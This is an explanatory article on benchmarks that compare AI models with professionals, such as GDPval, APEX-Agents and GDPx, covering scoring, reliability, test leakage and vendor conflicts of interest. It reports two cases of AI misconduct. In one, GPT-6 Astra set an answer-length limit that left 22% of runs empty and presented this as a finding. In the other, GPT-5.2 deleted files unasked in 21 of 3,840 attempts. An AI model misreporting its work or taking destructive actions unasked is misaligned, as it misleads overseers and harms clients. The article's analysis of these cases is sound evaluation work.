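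GDPval's main results come from rankings by professionals, not from rubrics. Another professional from the same occupation as the human expert sees the request and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, one of them by the expert, and ranks them. One comparison takes over an hour. The graders could sometimes guess who had produced a piece of work, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally named itself.

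When the test was released, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest. Graders rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons, compared with about 39% for GPT-5. They liked Claude's layouts and GPT-5's accuracy, so the score reflects both appearance and correctness. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors, among other things, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

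Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had won or tied 70.9% of comparisons by December 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 74.1%, according to AIgazine. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 won or tied 83.0%. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has no GDPval result. Artificial Analysis runs a version of the test that ranks models by points, which don't show how often a model beats a professional. Claude Opus 4.8 led that ranking in June 2026 with 1,890 points.

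A perfect win rate is probably out of reach however good models become. Two human graders agree on only 71% of comparisons, and when other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they preferred it to the professional's in 23% of their ratings. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest eventually comparing models with a strong model instead of a professional.

### APEX and APEX-Agents

Mercor's AI Productivity Index, or APEX, covers only four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, associate at a large law firm, and primary care physician. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 400 private cases and 100 public ones. Case writers first had to pass a paid trial in writing prompts and rubrics. A case takes a professional an estimated 2.7 hours, and the model gets all the source documents with the prompt.

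The rubrics have about 15 criteria each, down from 29 in the first version. In one case, a private equity firm asks what it would earn by selling a distributor of heating and cooling supplies. To meet one criterion, the answer must put the investors' annual return at 29.79%, or at least between 29.49% and 30.09%. The score is the average share of criteria met over eight attempts. In November 2025, GPT-5 led with 67.0%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 64.3%. The best score was 77.9% in law and 63.0% in banking.

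*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tests models on work that takes many steps across the files and software of a simulated company. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out each project, with one person playing the customer. The 33 resulting workplaces contain an average of 166 files each, along with email, calendars and other software. Experts then wrote 480 tasks, split evenly among the three professions. The rubrics average only four criteria, but a model must meet all of them to pass a task.

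Before release, experts who hadn't written the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. They found a minor problem in about 10%. The team looked for similar problems in the other 384 tasks, but nobody had solved those independently, so some faults probably remain. The tasks also took less time than their writers had estimated, averaging 1.37 hours instead of 1.70.

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest first score, 24.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 23.0%. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge. Its grades matched experts' marks 98.5% of the time and showed no clear bias toward its own answers, although the sample included only 84 criteria for those answers.

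Testing these models once per task doesn't show how consistently they succeed. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 11.0% all eight times. The 40.0% figure is of little use to a customer who can't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

The January scores are now a poor guide to what leading models can do. In February, the open model that Mercor had trained on similar tasks did slightly better on the corporate law tasks than the best January model, which had solved 25.9% of them. Later scores are hard to compare with these. According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a study of software tools for AI agents, Mercor revised the simulated software in July, and its public leaderboard runs models at their highest reasoning setting.

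### Which tests still separate the leading models

A test can separate leading models only if it leaves them room to improve and the gaps between them are larger than chance would produce. The table compares the best model on each of six tests with the best from another developer. It draws on OpenAI's announcement and on three other sources:

- Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, report on a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance.
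- The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* covers the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often a model's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a paid professional's.
- Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the everyday work of their own research group, Epoch AI.

| Test | Date | Best model | Best from another developer | Source |
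|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPx | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 19.3% | Claude Fable 5.2, 16.4% | Kan and colleagues |
| Epoch's own work | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 65% | Claude Fable 5.1, 65% | Hong and colleagues |
| AutomationBench | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 41.4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 31.4% | OpenAI |
| Agents' Last Exam | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 59.3% | Claude Opus 5, 55.5% | OpenAI |
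| HealthBench Professional | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 63.4% | Claude Fable 5, 60.9% | OpenAI |
| Remote Labor Index | 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 15.8% | GPT-5.5, 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |

AutomationBench and the Remote Labor Index show the largest gaps, but neither row includes the newest models. GDPx does, and it clearly separates OpenAI and Anthropic from Google, whose best model scored 10.9%. It can't reliably rank the top two models, because the 2.9 points between them amount to only about six of its 206 tasks. Both models also lose points when their safety filters block tasks in biology and computer security. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 in November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Fable 5.2's result leaves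 out nine tasks, so that comparison is also less exact.

The gap on HealthBench Professional is small enough that another judge might reverse it. OpenAI made the test, ran its competitors' models itself and graded the answers with GPT-5.4. But it adjusted the scores for length, which should reduce the advantage that long answers have on such rubrics.

Akyürek and colleagues report that in November 2025, the best models scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law on PRBench, and 0.39 and 0.37 on the hardest half of the tasks. Several generations of models have come out since, so these scores don't show the limit of current models.

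### How a score differs from real work

GDPval's tasks are one-off requests with complete instructions. A GDPval version of the contract question would attach the contract and its amendments and ask for the maximum exposure. A real client might send only the main contract. A good lawyer would then ask for any amendments and ask whether the customer had paid every fee, because both affect the answer. None of these tests measures whether a model would ask a client for missing information.

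Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this by cutting their prompts to 42% of the original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. APEX-Agents is closer to office work in this respect, since the model has to search for what it needs. But the request is still a single message, and the colleague who played the customer is no longer there to answer questions.

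Partial scores can also make models' work look better than it is. The models that Hong and colleagues tested met 65% of the criteria that Epoch's staff would have to meet, but Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer models didn't meet the staff standard either.

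The Epoch test is a little unfair to models, because a test that drops each task once models master it will always make them look unready. Its makers removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

A model that fails some of the time can still save money if a professional checks its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the average time per task as

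time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

A professional takes 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 minutes to review the model's version. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times as fast as the professional, but its version wins only 39% of the time. If the professional redoes the task whenever the model loses, the whole job takes about 360 minutes on average, only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-5.2's win rate of 70.9% and the same times, the average would be 231 minutes, or 1.75 times as fast.

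This estimate leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing work as catastrophic, for example for giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. If GPT-5 loses 61% of the time, that is about one task in 55. The same method puts the average saving from GPT-5 at $54 a task. If the reviewer catches nine out of ten catastrophic mistakes, the savings are wiped out when each missed one costs more than about $30,000 on average. Professionals make catastrophic mistakes too, but the researchers rated severity only for the model's mistakes, so the two rates can't be compared.

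An average score can completely hide errors such as deleting files without being asked. No task in APEX-Agents includes an instruction to delete a file, but GPT-5.2 deleted files in 21 of its 3,840 attempts, or about one in 180. The grading criteria cover only what a complete answer needs, so a model could delete a client's records and still pass. A company that wants to use such a model should ask for a separate count of these errors.

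### Most occupations have no good test

*A benchmark map of the US economy*, by the vendor Mercor, matches 29 benchmarks with the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and their typical tasks. Only 924 of the 18,797 listed tasks, about 5%, have at least five benchmark prompts. These tasks belong to 208 occupations, which average four or five such tasks each, while a typical occupation has about 20 tasks in total.

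The gaps exist partly because test makers concentrate on occupations with large total pay, as GDPval's did deliberately. Existing tests cover lawyers' tasks well but hardly cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three occupations. Only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations have any coverage.

Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all. The true figure may be lower, because Mercor included only benchmarks in which a model carries out a task instead of answering questions, and left out those that leading models had mastered. HealthBench and PRBench, which grade answers in conversations, probably didn't qualify. A language model matched the benchmarks to work tasks, and experts checked a sample of the matches. Mercor says the results are provisional and that an incomplete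 list of benchmarks makes coverage look too low. It also sells the expert work needed to fill the gaps, so it benefits if they look large.

Kan and colleagues argue that a test of frontier models should concentrate on fields where customers will pay for the best model, rather than aim for broad coverage, so GDPx leaves out government and real estate. That makes sense for tracking the most capable models, but it makes the test less useful to a court deciding whether its clerks should use a language model.

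### When test items leak into training

If a model has trained on a test's questions, a high score may only show that it remembers the answers. Developers can include test questions in training data by accident because they collect huge amounts of text from the web. Mercor has published all 480 APEX-Agents tasks with their files, rubrics and golden outputs. OpenAI has published the prompts and files for 220 GDPval tasks, and Scale AI has published 1,100 PRBench tasks with their rubrics.

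Publishing a test lets other researchers find wrong answer keys, rerun the grading and test models that the maker left out. The errors in Humanity's Last Exam make this a strong argument for openness. Test makers usually compromise by publishing some tasks and keeping others private. Scale AI holds back a PRBench set to check for leaks, and Mercor keeps the 400 cases behind its main APEX scores private.

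APEX shows how such a check could work. When Bencheck and colleagues ran ten models on the public and private cases in November 2025, the models scored 6 points lower on average on the public cases, which happened to be harder. If later models did equally well on both, leakage would be a likely explanation. A single model's result would be weak evidence, because individual models ranged from 12 points lower on the public cases to 1 point higher.

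Even private questions don't stay entirely secret. A vendor that tests a model through its developer's paid service has to send the prompts to the developer's computers, though it can keep the rubrics to itself. The vendor's own files can also leak, as the breach at Mercor showed.

### Training data that resembles the test

A developer can also prepare a model for a test without seeing any of its questions. To raise the model's score on APEX-Agents, for example, it could order a thousand new tasks about banking, consulting and law, set in invented companies with the same software and graded by short rubrics in the same style. Keeping the test questions private doesn't prevent this, because the developer doesn't need them to write similar tasks.

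Mercor's February experiment showed that such training can make a big difference. Hong and colleagues compare training a model to a benchmark with teaching a high school student to the SAT, and see it as one reason benchmark scores rise faster than AI's effect on the economy.

It isn't necessarily bad for customers, because if a test represents legal work well, a model trained for it should become better at legal work. But training is a problem if the model learns habits that help only on the test, such as looking in the kinds of file that usually contain the answer. The best way to tell is to try the model on tasks that other people designed. Mercor's model scored higher on OpenAI's GDPval after training, which suggests that it learned more than how to pass Mercor's own test.

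### Vendors that publish the tests

Mercor, which publishes APEX, and Scale AI, which publishes PRBench, both sell training data, so each has a financial interest in the results. Developers whose models do poorly on a hard test may decide they need more expert data, and a vendor can advertise the gain when a customer's score rises after buying some. A vendor could also unintentionally give one customer an advantage by assigning the same experts to that customer's training data and to the private test. OpenAI is no more neutral, since its own models compete on its test, GDPval, although a competitor's model ranked first in the initial results.

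Vendors have good reasons to make these tests anyway. They already employ the experts they need, and few others could afford to hire 256 of them, as Mercor did for APEX-Agents. Bencheck and colleagues argue that most benchmarks are too academic to show whether a model can do valuable work. Akyürek and colleagues say that earlier rubric-based tests were often private or small, which kept other researchers from using them.

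Their main safeguards are private questions and open methods. Mercor has published the software that runs and grades its tests, and the APEX paper lists the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the physician Eric Topol among its co-authors. Outsiders can check the arithmetic and the judge, but not whether a private case resembles one that a customer bought. They can inspect every task in APEX-Agents, but this access also lets anyone train models on those tasks.

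No outside study seems to have measured how much these conflicts affect scores. An organization that sells no training data could hold the private questions and run the tests, using experts who don't write for developers. Vendors could also disclose which developers had bought data for the occupations in a test, but their contracts usually require them to keep clients' names secret.
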